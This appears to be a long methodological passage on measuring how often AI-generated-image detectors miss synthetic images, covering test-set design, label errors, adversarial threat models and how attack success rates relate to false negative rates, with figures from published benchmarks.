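A detector's miss rate can depend on the subjects of the test images, even when the real and synthetic images match in subject. Guillaro and colleagues plotted three detectors' scores for synthetic images made from two photographic collections, RAISE and COCO, and compared each set only with photographs from the same collection. For the same detector and generator, such as DALL-E 3, most scores could fall on the synthetic side of the threshold with one collection and on the real side with the other. A report of a miss rate for DALL-E 3 should therefore describe the prompts used to generate the images.

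Filtering can create a difference in quality between the real and synthetic images. Li and colleagues discarded synthetic images with low attractiveness scores and removed obvious fakes by hand, but drew their real images at random from two collections of faces and one of general photographs. Removing obvious fakes presumably raises the miss rate. Removing unattractive images may lower it, since detectors missed fewer of the attractive ones in the REALIS dataset. Testers can't determine the net effect without running the detectors on the discarded images, so it is useful to keep them. Applying the same filters to both classes, as the REALIS team did, prevents a gap in quality.

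Leaks between training and test data also lower the miss rate. Suppose three generators each make an image of the same red barn from one prompt. If two of the images are in the training set and the third is in the test set, a detector can catch the third because it has memorized the barn. In REALIS, Gushchin and colleagues therefore split the data by prompt, which keeps each photograph in the same set as its three or four synthetic counterparts. Ding and colleagues also kept synthetic images with the same prompt together, and they grouped their real images by topic.

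Splitting images by prompt does not separate the generators used for training from those used for testing. All 26 generators in AIGI-26 contribute to both training and test images, so the benchmark's main results describe detectors trained on images from every generator in the test set. Ding and colleagues' own detector, MAFDNet, missed 13% of synthetic test images and wrongly flagged 10% of real ones. On DailyBench, a separate collection, it missed 35% and wrongly flagged 26%. DailyBench shares at least three of its seven generators with AIGI-26, so unfamiliar generators can explain only part of the increase in errors. Differences in prompts, photographs and processing presumably account for the rest.

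### Which generators, and how old

Ding and colleagues also ran 15 published detectors, as released, on AIGI-26, whose generators all date from 2025 and 2026. Twelve caught fewer than 12% of the synthetic images. The other three caught 33% to 51%, but wrongly flagged 22% to 61% of the real ones. No detector's average precision exceeded 59%, where guessing would give about 50%, so changing the thresholds could not have made them accurate.

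The same methods do well on older images. According to *SlopeGuard* (2026), which presents a rival detector, three of them, LTD, DFFreq and BSF, reach about 93% to 94% accuracy on AIGCDetectBench, a benchmark of 17 older generators. On AIGI-26 they missed 96%, 99.5% and 99.9% of synthetic images. Newer generators may not account for the whole drop, because AIGI-26 also re-encodes every file as JPEG, and a detector that relies on compression traces would fail on it whatever the generator's age. A tester can separate the two causes by re-encoding the older benchmark in the same way and measuring the miss rate again.

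Newer training data helps detectors miss fewer synthetic images. After Ding and colleagues retrained LTD on 12,660 images from AIGI-26, it missed 2% of the synthetic test images, but it also wrongly flagged 24% of the real ones.

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent comparison on new generators, a competition held with the computer-vision conference CVPR. Its dataset contains 108,750 real images and 185,750 synthetic ones from 42 generators released between 2022 and 2026. The organisers wrote prompts from descriptions of the real images and matched the real and synthetic images in resolution, shape and JPEG quality. They gave competitors training images from 20 open generators and held back most of the strongest open models and all the proprietary ones for the later stages.

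The two final test sets had about 2,500 images each, half of them real and half from ten generators. To stop competitors from comparing near-copies, the organisers never put a photograph and its synthetic counterpart in the same test. They applied one to five changes in sequence to half the images of each class, drawing on a pool that reached 36 types over the competition. Most were ordinary processing, such as cropping, blur and repeated compression, and a few were attacks designed to erase watermarks. They processed both classes alike because otherwise a detector could identify synthetic images by the signs of processing.

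511 participants registered, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The organisers ranked the teams by AUROC on the processed images, averaged over the two test sets.

| Place | Team | AUROC, unprocessed | AUROC, processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MICV | 0.9974 | 0.9723 |
| 2 | Ant International | 0.9972 | 0.9721 |
| 3 | TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.9786 | 0.9251 |
| 5 | vincentlc | 0.9527 | 0.8730 |
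| 9 | Shallow Real | 0.9953 | 0.8336 |

Shallow Real had the third-best score on unprocessed images but came ninth. The top two teams combined several very large vision models and trained them on about a million images or more, many of them deliberately damaged. Their results show that a detector can rank recent images well even after heavy processing. The published detectors tested on AIGI-26 could not do this even on unprocessed images.

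The competition measured only AUROC, not miss rates. Under the normal-curve model from the previous section, the winner's two AUROCs would correspond roughly to missing 5% of unprocessed synthetic images and 35% of processed ones at an FPR of 1%. Detector scores need not follow normal curves, so the true miss rates could differ a good deal.

Averaging over generators can hide as much variation as averaging over thresholds. In AIGIBench, SAFE missed 0.2% of images from FLUX.1-dev and 98% of those from DALL-E 3. Its overall FNR of 37% is far from both figures, and would change if the benchmark included more images from one generator than from the other. The overall figure also covers five sets of face swaps, in which most of the picture is a real photograph. A tester should report the FNR for each generator and put partly edited images in a separate row.

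Any list of generators also goes out of date. The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS (MNW) benchmark is designed to have its contents replaced regularly. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, launched it with 250 images from each of 43 generators and argue that a few images from many generators are more useful than millions from a few. Small sets are also practical for generators that work only through a website, where somebody has to collect images by hand. Microsoft's project page lists spring 2026 as the latest update. Because the contents change, reports of miss rates on MNW should state the benchmark's version, and detectors can be compared fairly only on the same version.

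The benchmark is also kept small to make it less useful as training data. The licence forbids training on it, but Roca and colleagues admit that they cannot enforce this, and they advise buyers not to judge commercial detectors by it. Several NTIRE teams trained on public benchmarks, including GenImage, AIGIBench and Chameleon, so those benchmarks can no longer fairly measure the miss rates of these teams' detectors.

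All the images that the MNW team generated are synthetic, so the tester has to bring real images to set the threshold.

### Real images and doubtful labels

Many test sets take their real images from one source. GenImage uses ImageNet, and AIGI-26 uses a collection of web images selected for their looks. The previous section showed how much the FPR at a fixed threshold can vary between sources, and a detector can also learn the style of a single source. It is better to use several sources, as Cheng and colleagues did with five collections and the NTIRE organisers with three, and better still to report each one separately.

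The age of the real photographs matters too. Guillaro and colleagues point out that one method, which finds matching photographs by reverse image search, does not represent real images made after 2021. Recent phones merge several exposures and often sharpen or reconstruct detail with neural networks, so their photographs may carry traces that older ones lack. *SSAFE* (2026) includes recent smartphone photographs in its test set. The detector classified 98.3% of the real images as real, but that figure combines the phone photographs with images from stock-photo sites, so it does not show how phone processing affects false alarms.

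The right label for an image may be unclear. A photograph whose owner has used AI to remove a passer-by is partly real and partly synthetic. Roca and colleagues list images with AI-repainted areas separately for this reason and note that they are generally harder for detectors to classify. Counting them as synthetic raises the FNR, and counting them as real probably raises the FPR. Phone photographs with heavy neural processing pose a milder version of the same problem, so the tester should state how both kinds will be labelled before running any detector.

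Labels from the web are less reliable still. Li and colleagues collected some of their synthetic images from social networks by searching for hashtags such as #aiart and #fakephoto. A person might well attach the second to an ordinary photograph edited by hand. If a share e of the images labelled synthetic are really photographs, the test reports

measured FNR = (1 − e) × true FNR + e × (1 − FPR).

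If 5% of the images labeled synthetic are photographs, a detector with an FPR of 1% and a true FNR of 10% will have a measured FNR of 14.5%, because the photographs it correctly passes count as false negatives.

The opposite error, synthetic images among the real ones, does more damage when it affects the calibration set. The normal-curve example gave a clean FNR of 25% at an FPR of 1%. If just 1% of the calibration images are actually synthetic, they take up many of the highest scores and push the threshold from 2.33 to 2.67, which raises the FNR to 37%. With 2%, the FNR is 55%, and the tester still believes the FPR is 1% when it has fallen to about 0.1% on genuine photographs. A strict FPR makes the problem worse, because only a few images determine the threshold.

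Images scraped from the web may themselves be AI-generated, and this risk is growing. Partly for this reason, *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) introduces a synthetic test set without new matching photographs. Two of the three collections behind the NTIRE photographs date from 2021, before the current generators existed, so they are fairly safe but somewhat dated. For recent photographs, the safest source is one whose origin the tester knows, such as files taken directly from cameras and phones. Manual filtering, which *SSAFE* used, is weaker protection because people are poor at spotting synthetic images.

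Experts sometimes cannot determine the label. MNW includes cases that journalists and fact-checkers sent to a forensic panel, which marked each one as likely manipulated, likely authentic or inconsistent. The panel used "inconsistent" when poor quality or missing context prevented a conclusion. Testers can reasonably leave these cases out because they cannot score a detector without knowing the correct answer. But these cases are probably harder than average, so excluding them will tend to make the measured miss rate too low. Testers should report how many they excluded.

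### Images selected because they are hard

Some benchmarks keep only the most deceptive synthetic images. To build one of these, Chameleon, Yan, Li and colleagues (*A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*, 2024) collected more than 150,000 synthetic images from online art communities. They removed small files, duplicates and images that did not fit their descriptions, then showed each remaining image to two annotators, who did not know whether it was synthetic. They kept only the 11,170 images that both annotators took for photographs. The 14,863 real images came from sources such as the photography site Unsplash.

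Almost all of the nine detectors that Yan and colleagues tested classified most of the synthetic images as real. *MiraGe* (2025), a later detector, had the highest accuracy in its paper's comparison, at around 69% to 71%, but a program that called every image in Chameleon real would be right 57% of the time. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that the scores of real and synthetic Chameleon images overlapped heavily for all nine detectors it examined, so recalibrating the threshold helped in most cases but could not always fix the result.

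Chameleon's miss rates apply to images that have fooled two people. Suppose that such images make up 7% of all synthetic images, and that a detector misses 90% of them and 10% of the rest. Its overall FNR is 0.07 × 90% + 0.93 × 10%, or about 16%. A miss rate of 90% would be far too high for a platform that screens every upload, but it might be close to right for a newsroom that checks only pictures its editors already find convincing.

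Selecting images that existing detectors miss is riskier. If a tester keeps only the images that detector A misses, A has an FNR of 100% by construction. Detectors that resemble A will also do badly, and a detector that works differently will look better than it is, because nobody has searched for its weaknesses. The REALIS team avoided this kind of selection, but the NTIRE organisers used their own detectors to find the most difficult kinds of processing, so the scores on processed images come from a deliberately hard mixture.

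Hard sets are useful for comparing detectors that would all miss almost no easy images. To keep the result interpretable, the tester can publish the selection rule, the share of images it kept, and the FNR on a random sample from the same generators. An attacker may make the same selection by generating many images and posting only those that a detector labels as real. The FNR under attack should then include the effect of this selection, and the threat model should include the number of images the attacker may try.

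## Specifying the attacker and the permitted change to the image

A detector's miss rate under attack applies only to the attacker it was measured against, since the same detector can catch nearly every image from one attacker and almost none from another. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) was among the first papers to measure this rate. Its main target was a neural network trained on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half generated by ProGAN. The network also detected images from ten other generators, and its AUROC stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring.

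Carlini and Farid set the detector's threshold at a false positive rate of 5% and altered synthetic images with full access to the network. They measured each change as the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of 0.02 raised the miss rate to 50%, and a change of 0.1 raised it to 99.9%. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of 0.1, spread evenly, moves each value by about a fifteenth of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Saving the altered image as a PNG therefore rounded the change away and undid the attack, so Carlini and Farid designed a version that moves values by whole steps and survives saving. A tester should likewise score the saved file that an attacker would upload.

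They also tried an attack without access to the target detector. They trained a weaker detector of their own, altered images to fool it, and tested the target detector on those images. Its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.22.

The network was unusually easy to fool, since an object-recognition network of the same design required a change more than 16 times as large. The average change that fooled the detector formed a regular grid aligned with the blocks of JPEG compression, and Carlini and Farid suspected a JPEG artefact in the training data. If they were right, format bias both lowers the clean FNR and gives an attacker an artefact that is easy to imitate.

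Carlini and Farid studied small changes to the image because an attack that succeeds under tight limits suggests that freer attacks would be easier. They did not believe that real attackers would limit themselves to invisible changes. Resizing or recompressing an image often cuts the true positive rate by more than ten percentage points, and somebody who needs a portrait for a fake profile can use almost any portrait.

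### The parts of a threat model

The permitted change defines a set A(x) of files that the attacker may make from a synthetic image x. Processing on upload, written T, then alters the chosen file before the detector scores it. For an attacker able to search the whole set, the miss rate at threshold τ is

FNR(A) = share of synthetic images x for which some x′ in A(x) gives f(T(x′)) < τ.

What the attacker knows and how often they may query the detector determine how well they can search A, the set of permitted files. Widening A never lowers FNR(A), because every file allowed before is still allowed. A test attack finds only some of the files that would pass as real, so the rate it measures is a lower bound on FNR(A), apart from sampling error.

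| Attack | What the attacker needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The detector's full parameters | Brief computation for each image |
| Partial knowledge | Some components, such as the pretrained model inside the detector | Training a stand-in for the rest |
| Transfer | Other detectors for the same task | Offline computation, and at most one query to check the result |
| Universal pattern | Usually the same as for transfer | One longer computation, then almost nothing per image |
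| Query | The detector's answers | Hundreds or thousands of queries per image, which an operator may notice or limit |

An attacker's partial knowledge of a detector can vary widely, and *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) shows how to test it in steps, using detectors that add a small classifier to a large pretrained vision model. The attacker starts with the same training data and image preparation as the detector's developer, then loses one piece of knowledge at a time, until even the pretrained model is unknown. A white-box attack serves as the upper limit. Comparing the steps can show which information protects a detector when it is kept secret.

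Attacks on some detectors do not fit the usual division into white-box and black-box. Reconstruction-based detectors, like the one in Zhou and Wang's test, check how closely a generator's autoencoder can rebuild an image. Anyone who made the image with an open generator already has that autoencoder. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) made synthetic images harder to rebuild without using any details of a particular detector. They altered 300 synthetic images and left 100 photographs unchanged. When each pixel value could change by at most 3 or 4 brightness steps out of 255, the AUROC of the three detectors they tested generally fell to 0.5 or lower. The attack still worked when it used a different autoencoder from the detector's.

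The threat model should also state which images the attacker alters. In *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), a white-box attack with a limit of 8 steps cut the accuracy of three reconstruction-based detectors to nearly 0%. Half the test images were photographs, so accuracy could fall that low only if the attack altered photographs too. Demchenko and colleagues' design is closer to what an FNR measures.

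Timing also matters because, as Carlini and Farid point out, a forger who responds to a platform's deployed detector has the advantage, while a fact-checker who later examines an old picture may know the forger's methods. Most tests freeze the detector and then attack it, which matches the platform's situation but is too pessimistic for the fact-checker's.

Some developers state which attacks their robustness claims exclude. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which introduces a new detector, limits its claims to images rebuilt by a generator, transfer attacks and ordinary processing, and explicitly excludes white-box attacks and attacks optimised against the detector itself. Readers can therefore see that the reported figures don't cover the most capable attackers.

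### RAID's design and results

Running attacks takes skill and computing time, so Eddoubi and colleagues released RAID, a set of images that they had already altered. They started with 4,800 photographs from the web and used the captions as prompts for four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL, and DeepFloyd IF), which produced 19,200 synthetic images. They gave each synthetic image the same format and compression as its photograph and cropped all the images to 256 by 256 pixels.

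They then computed changes intended to fool seven detectors of different designs at once. They had first retrained four of the detectors because the released versions did poorly on these images. They applied three attack methods to all 24,000 images, limiting the change to 8, 16 or 32 brightness steps out of 255. Using every combination of method and limit produced 216,000 altered images, 172,800 of them synthetic and 43,200 photographs.

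The table shows how results at the middle limit depend on the relation between the attack and the detector. Each row gives the range across detectors.

| Attack | Detectors tested | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The group of seven | 0.73–0.99 | 0.00–0.05 |
| Transfer from the other six | The group of seven | 0.73–0.99 | 0.02–0.36 |
| Transfer from all seven (the released images) | Five published detectors outside the group | 0.70–0.93 | 0.15–0.67 |
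| Transfer from all seven (the released images) | Four simple classifiers on pretrained models | 0.82–0.89 | 0.65–0.75 |

Transfer from a single detector was much less reliable. Images altered to fool one CLIP-based detector cut the AUROC of the other two CLIP-based detectors to 0.03 and 0.06, but two convolutional networks still scored 0.93 on them. Whichever of the seven detectors was used as the only source, the attack barely affected at least one other. A developer who tests against only one source can therefore make a detector look robust by choosing a source with a different design.

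Eddoubi and colleagues recommend using RAID only to show that a detector is not robust. A detector that does badly on it fails even when the attacker has no access to that detector, but one that does well may still fail against a white-box attack or against images made with different source detectors. The false negative rate on RAID is again a lower bound on the rate an attacker could cause, since RAID tries only one or a few of the many files that an attacker could make from each image.

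The reasoning is sound, but a bad result on RAID does not necessarily mean a high FNR, because altered photographs may cause part of the reported proportional fall in AUROC. A tester can still get an FNR from RAID by setting a threshold at an FPR of 1%, for which the 4,800 unaltered photographs are enough, and then scoring only the altered synthetic images, separately for each limit.

The team's small test of commercial services comes close to this. They submitted 50 photographs, 50 synthetic images and altered versions of the synthetic ones, and used a threshold of 0.5. Sightengine missed 34% of the synthetic images before the attack and all of them afterwards. Hive's miss rate rose from 40% to 56%. Neither service flagged any of the photographs as synthetic. Hive had missed none of Guo and colleagues' 100 unaltered synthetic images, so RAID's images were evidently harder to detect even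 before the attack, perhaps because they are small crops with web-like compression.

### The spread between attacks

Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, tested five attacks on four research detectors, two based on CLIP and two convolutional networks. None of the attacks used the target's parameters, and all had a limit of 8 steps. They altered photographs as well as synthetic images, so an AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate the photographs as more likely to be synthetic than the synthetic images.

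The tests also simulated the processing that social media platforms apply to images. Medium processing shrinks the image to 75% of its size and applies strong JPEG compression. Heavy processing adds blur and noise, shrinks the image to half its size and compresses it further. The table gives the average AUROC of the four detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and matching photographs.

| Attack | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
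|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Up to 500 queries per image | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Transfer from one other detector | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| One universal pattern per class | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Transfer from three other detectors | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| The same, designed to transfer better | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Heavy processing removed much of the strongest attack's effect, but it also made the detectors much less effective. The fair comparison for the 0.48 result is therefore 0.71, the result for unattacked images after the same processing. Comparing it with 0.98 would blame the attacker for damage that the platform caused. Measuring an FNR fairly likewise requires processing the calibration photographs, the clean synthetic images and the attacked images in the same way.

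Milder processing can also weaken attacks, though not equally against every detector. When Eddoubi and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 75 to images altered at the middle limit, their measure of the attack's effect fell from 87–98% to 45–67% on the three CLIP-based detectors but hardly changed on the other four. They had not designed the images to survive processing, and they expect that a determined attacker could do better. A lower miss rate after compressing RAID's images therefore shows only that these particular changes are fragile.

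A weak test can easily make a detector seem robust. Corvi, one of the convolutional networks, had an AUROC on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images of 1.00 without an attack, at least 0.94 against attacks transferred from any single detector, and 0.85 against attacks transferred from three detectors. The strongest attack reduced it to 0.14.

Mavali and colleagues also tried that attack on Hive's free web service, with 100 photographs and 100 synthetic images. Hive's average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.77, but most of the new errors were on photographs. At a limit of 8 steps, the FPR on altered photographs rose from 1% to 48%, while the FNR rose only from 4% to 16%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that the changes leave traces like those in synthetic images. An attacker trying to get synthetic images classified as photographs would have succeeded far less often than one would infer from the AUROC.

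Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, attacked 17 detectors with their own method. They counted an attack as successful if it reversed a correct verdict. On their main set of detectors, the average success rate was 99.6% with full access and 50.5% by transfer. The transfer average combines very different rates for real and synthetic images, as the results for four of the detectors show. All the altered images were made using one source detector.

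| Detector | Success on synthetic images | Success on photographs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | 88.4% | 5.8% | 47.1% |
| LGrad | 85.8% | 14.6% | 50.2% |
| GramNet | 99.2% | 76.4% | 87.8% |
| UnivFD | 1.7% | 31.5% | 16.6% |

The combined figure understates by about half the risk that FreqNet and LGrad will miss a synthetic image someone is trying to hide, and it overstates that risk about tenfold for UnivFD. Diao and colleagues could not explain why UnivFD's verdicts on synthetic images held up so well. Hive's results show a similar pattern to UnivFD's, but Carlini and Farid's network was easier to fool with synthetic images than with photographs. Detectors differ in which kind of error an attack mostly causes, so the tester has to measure it for each one.

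An attack's success rate can also be low because the detector already misses most of the synthetic images. A detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images missed 98.8% of images from another generator, ADM, before any attack. An attack then reversed only 5% of its correct verdicts on ADM images and photographs, because nearly all of those verdicts were on photographs, which this attack rarely affected. Diao and colleagues conclude that testing robustness on images that a detector already misses is futile. That is right for evaluating the attack, but an attacker who can choose the generator would simply use ADM. The threat model should therefore state which generators the attacker can use.

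### Why prepared images understate the risk

Eddoubi and colleagues finished RAID's images without knowing which detectors people would later test on them. The developer of a new detector can study these fixed images, train on them and adjust the design, but a real attacker can respond to those adjustments. An adaptive attack starts from the detector's actual design, including any defence, and looks for changes to the image that defeat the whole system.

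Mavali and colleagues' test of a defence illustrates the problem. They replaced the CLIP model inside UnivFD with a version that other researchers had trained to give similar features for an image and slightly altered copies of it. They made two variants, the second trained to withstand larger changes. The table shows the AUROC averaged over three image sets.

| Detector | No attack | Strongest transfer attack |
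|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Sturdier version 1 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Sturdier version 2 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The defence helped a great deal, though it lowered AUROC on unattacked images by 3 to 7 points. However, the team reused the attacks from its earlier experiments, which were not designed around the new feature extractor. An attacker who knew about the change could use the more robust CLIP model as the source model, and the AUROC would presumably fall below 0.69 and 0.76. The size of that drop is unknown, and it matters more to an operator than the results in the table.

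The full version of RDD, a reconstruction-based detector, adds a second score that measures how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the image's compressed form. Demchenko and colleagues found that this score became more useful as their changes to the images grew, because the changes pushed synthetic images away from what the diffusion model had learned. This reduced the attack's effect on the full detector. But their attack targeted only the autoencoder, and they did not test one that accounts for both scores, so the full version's advantage has been shown only against an attacker who ignores the second score.

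A defence can also make a detector look robust when the detector has actually stopped working. After Diao and colleagues trained one detector on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, its accuracy was 50.6% on clean images and 49.9% under attack. The attack barely changed the result because the detector's accuracy was already near chance. Testers should always report the clean FNR and FPR beside the FNR under attack.

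Prepared images are still useful for rejecting weak detectors with little effort. Before claiming that a detector is robust, its developer has to attack it, preferably with help from someone motivated to break it.

### Checking that the test attack is strong

A low miss rate under attack can mean that the detector is good or that the attack is bad. The tester can tell these apart with a few checks.

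The simplest check of an attack's strength is to give it more computation. If the miss rate keeps rising, the earlier figure was too low. *RAID*'s main attack passed this check reasonably well, since tripling the computation changed its success by at most 4.6 points. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines published defences, includes one whose developers had probably stopped their attacks before they reached full strength. More computation can weaken a transfer attack by making the changes too specific to the source detectors, so the tester should try several amounts and keep the best result.

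Another check is to start the search from several random points near the original image. Some detectors have scores that barely respond to small changes around an image, which leaves the search without a useful direction. This problem, called gradient masking, can make a fragile detector look robust. Diao and colleagues found signs of it in synthetic-image detectors. Adding a random start to one standard attack raised its average transfer success from 40.4% to 58.6%. In RAID, by contrast, results from three random starts varied by at most 1.4 points.

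A control with plain noise shows whether the attack does more than damage the image. In RAID, as described in the first section, the attack lowered AUROC several times as much as random noise did. That gap shows that the optimisation matters, but not that the attack is as strong as possible, because even a mediocre attack should beat noise. The control is also informative when the gap is small, because an unskilled attacker can exploit a detector that misses half of all synthetic images after random noise.

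Trying a different attack method can reveal more than adding computation. Eddoubi and colleagues compared their main method with one designed to transfer between models. When they varied the main method's computation, it had seemed that more would add little to its success. But at the strictest limit, its average success was 71%, compared with 86% for the alternative.

Two further checks follow from the definition of FNR(A). First, an attacker with full access can do anything that an attacker without access can, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack is not at full strength. For example, Diao and colleagues' transfer attack succeeded on 76.4% of images against a detector called EfficientNet without access to it, while two competing attacks that had access to EfficientNet as one of three source models succeeded on 69.9% and 75.5%. Second, if the limit is loosened until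 the attacker may change the image completely, the miss rate should approach 100%, because the attacker could submit any photograph that the detector passes. If the rate levels off lower, something is wrong with the attack or the code.

The tester should publish the attack's settings and how they chose them. Different settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude, according to the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which advise choosing stronger settings when in doubt.

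### Does the altered image still serve its purpose?

An attacked image is useful to the attacker only if it passes the detector and still convinces people. Most tests therefore limit how much any colour value may change. This limit, written ε, is easy to enforce and compare, but it doesn't measure visible damage. Mavali and colleagues gave all five attacks the same limit, yet each attack's average SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, ranged from 0.87 to 0.94.

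SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images in small windows. Let m and m′ be the average brightness of the window in the original and altered image, s and s′ the standard deviations, and c the covariance. Then

SSIM = (2mm′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / [(m² + m′² + C₁)(s² + s′² + C₂)],

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable. A value of 1 means identical images. If an attack adds random noise of standard deviation n and leaves the average brightness alone, the formula reduces to

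SSIM = (2s² + C₂) / (2s² + n² + C₂).

With the usual C₂ of 0.0009, noise of 0.03 (about 8 steps out of 255) gives an SSIM of 0.98 in a patch of grass with s = 0.15 and 0.55 in a patch of clear sky with s = 0.01. The same change is less visible in texture than on smooth surfaces, so an average SSIM partly reflects how much sky the test images contain.

LPIPS, another common measure, passes both images through a pretrained neural network and compares the internal activations, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A score of 0 means the images are identical, and higher scores mean they differ more. The next table gives both measures for RAID. The last two columns show the attack's average success, by RAID's measure, on detectors left out of the attacked group.

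| Limit (steps of 255) | LPIPS | SSIM | Main method | Best of three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 71% | 86% |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 82% | 90% |
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 89% | 90% |

At the loosest limit, 32, the altered images have lost much of their original structure, so a high miss rate there is partly due to damage to the images. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore don't call their changes imperceptible, and they describe the limits of 16 and 32 as bounded worst cases. They still advise developers to report results at both, arguing that transfer attacks usually need larger changes. Their own comparison weakens this advice, since the best method did nearly as well at 8 as at 32. A report should include results at 8, because that limit is the most relevant of the three to someone who needs a convincing picture.

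LPIPS and SSIM can disagree about how much an attack changes an image. At a limit of 3 steps, Demchenko and colleagues' two attacks left SSIM at about 0.96 but gave LPIPS values of about 0.24 and 0.38. Their images are closer to the originals than RAID's are at 8 steps when measured by SSIM, but much further away when measured by LPIPS. Image sizes differ between the two tests, and one of Demchenko and colleagues' attacks uses LPIPS in its calculations, which may push the changes towards patterns that LPIPS is sensitive to. Whatever the cause, a tester who reports only the more favourable measure can make an attack look much less visible than the other measure would suggest.

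Human judgement is the better test if the tester has the resources and asks viewers the right question. Asking them to compare the altered image with the original is too strict, because the attacker's audience never sees the original. A more realistic study mixes altered synthetic images, unaltered ones and photographs, and asks viewers whether each is a photograph and whether anything looks wrong with it. The altered images still serve their purpose if viewers accept them about as often as the unaltered synthetic ones. Viewers should see the images at the size the audience would, because noise that ruins a news photograph on a large screen may be invisible in a profile picture.

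The tester then needs to choose a rule, before running the attack, for images that fail the quality standard. Dropping them changes the denominator and can inflate the miss rate, since the images that remain are the ones that were easy to alter discreetly. It is better to keep every image and count an altered version as a miss only if it meets the quality standard and the detector fails to flag it. If no altered version qualifies, the attacker can still use the original, so the image counts as a miss only if the detector fails to flag the original.

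### Curves instead of single figures

Any single limit is somewhat arbitrary, so the most useful result is a curve of the FNR against the permitted change, with the threshold fixed throughout. Readers can then look up the FNR at the limit they consider reasonable. Carlini and Farid published such a curve in 2020, changing each pixel by at most one brightness step and counting the pixels they had to change. Changing 1% of the pixels made the detector miss half of the synthetic images. Changing 2% raised this to 71%, 4% to 90%, and 11% to nearly all.

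There are two ways to draw such a curve. The tester can run the attack separately at each limit, as Eddoubi and colleagues did, or search for the smallest change that gets each image past the detector. With the second method, the curve is a simple count:

FNR(ε) = share of synthetic images whose smallest successful change is at most ε.

At ε = 0 the FNR under attack equals the clean FNR, and it cannot fall as ε grows, because an attacker who may change each pixel value by 8 steps may also change it by 4. The measured rate can still fall if the tester runs the attack separately at each limit. On the difficult Chameleon images, Hive missed 4 of 50 synthetic images before Mavali and colleagues' attack, 7 at a limit of 4 steps and 4 at a limit of 8. The tester should therefore count an image as missed at a given limit if the detector misses any version within that limit. Here that would make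 the FNR at 8 steps at least 7 of 50, or 14%.

The same graph should also include a curve for random noise of the same size and one for attacked images after the platform has processed them. If the curve for processed images starts higher at ε = 0, the platform's processing accounts for the difference. Demchenko and colleagues plotted AUROC against LPIPS and SSIM, alongside curves for compression, blur and noise. Plotting FNR instead of AUROC would show what share of synthetic images the detector misses at each level of visible damage. Marking the point where viewers begin to reject the altered images would show how much of the curve matters.

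## Counting misses across images, attacks and attempts

Once a tester has fixed the threshold, the images and the threat model, the test produces a long list of verdicts, which the tester still has to turn into a number. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 synthetic images before any attack. The tester alters all 100 with attack A and, separately, with attack B. The 20 images missed at first escape in every version. The other 80 divide as follows:

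| Images caught at first | Escape after attack A | Escape after attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | No |
| 10 | No | Yes |
| 30 | No | No |

A paper could truthfully report any of these figures:

- 44%, the average share of initially caught images that an attack gets past the detector
- 50%, the same share for the stronger attack, A
- 55%, the average FNR under attack
- 60%, the FNR under attack A
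- 70%, the share of images that escape in at least one version

### Success rates and miss rates

The attack success rate (ASR) usually means the share of initially detected images that escape after the attack. It leaves out images that the detector missed from the start, while the FNR under attack counts every synthetic image. If the initially missed images still count as missed, then

FNR under attack = clean FNR + (1 − clean FNR) × ASR.

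For attack A this gives 20% + 80% × 50% = 60%.

ASR is useful for comparing attacks on one detector, but it can rank detectors wrongly because each detector has its own denominator. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026), which tests detectors against image-processing tools collected from the web, starts with 105 images and computes ASR only on those a detector catches before the attack. If one detector catches 100 of the 105 and a tool gets 30 of those past it, its ASR is 30% and it now misses 33% of all the images. If a second detector catches only 20 and the tool gets 5 of those past it, its ASR is lower, at 25%, but it now misses 86% of all the images.

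ASR is undefined when a detector classified no images correctly before the attack. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) attacked several detectors on 1,000 synthetic and 1,000 real images, altering only the images that each detector had classified correctly. The detector FIRE had classified no real images correctly, so it had no ASR for real images. Similarly, a detector that misses every synthetic image has no ASR for synthetic images, although its FNR is 100%. Another detector, D3, had an ASR of 96.7% on synthetic images and still classified 24 of them correctly after the attack. These figures imply that D3 caught about 730 of the 1,000 synthetic images before the attack, so its FNR rose from roughly 27% to 97.6%.

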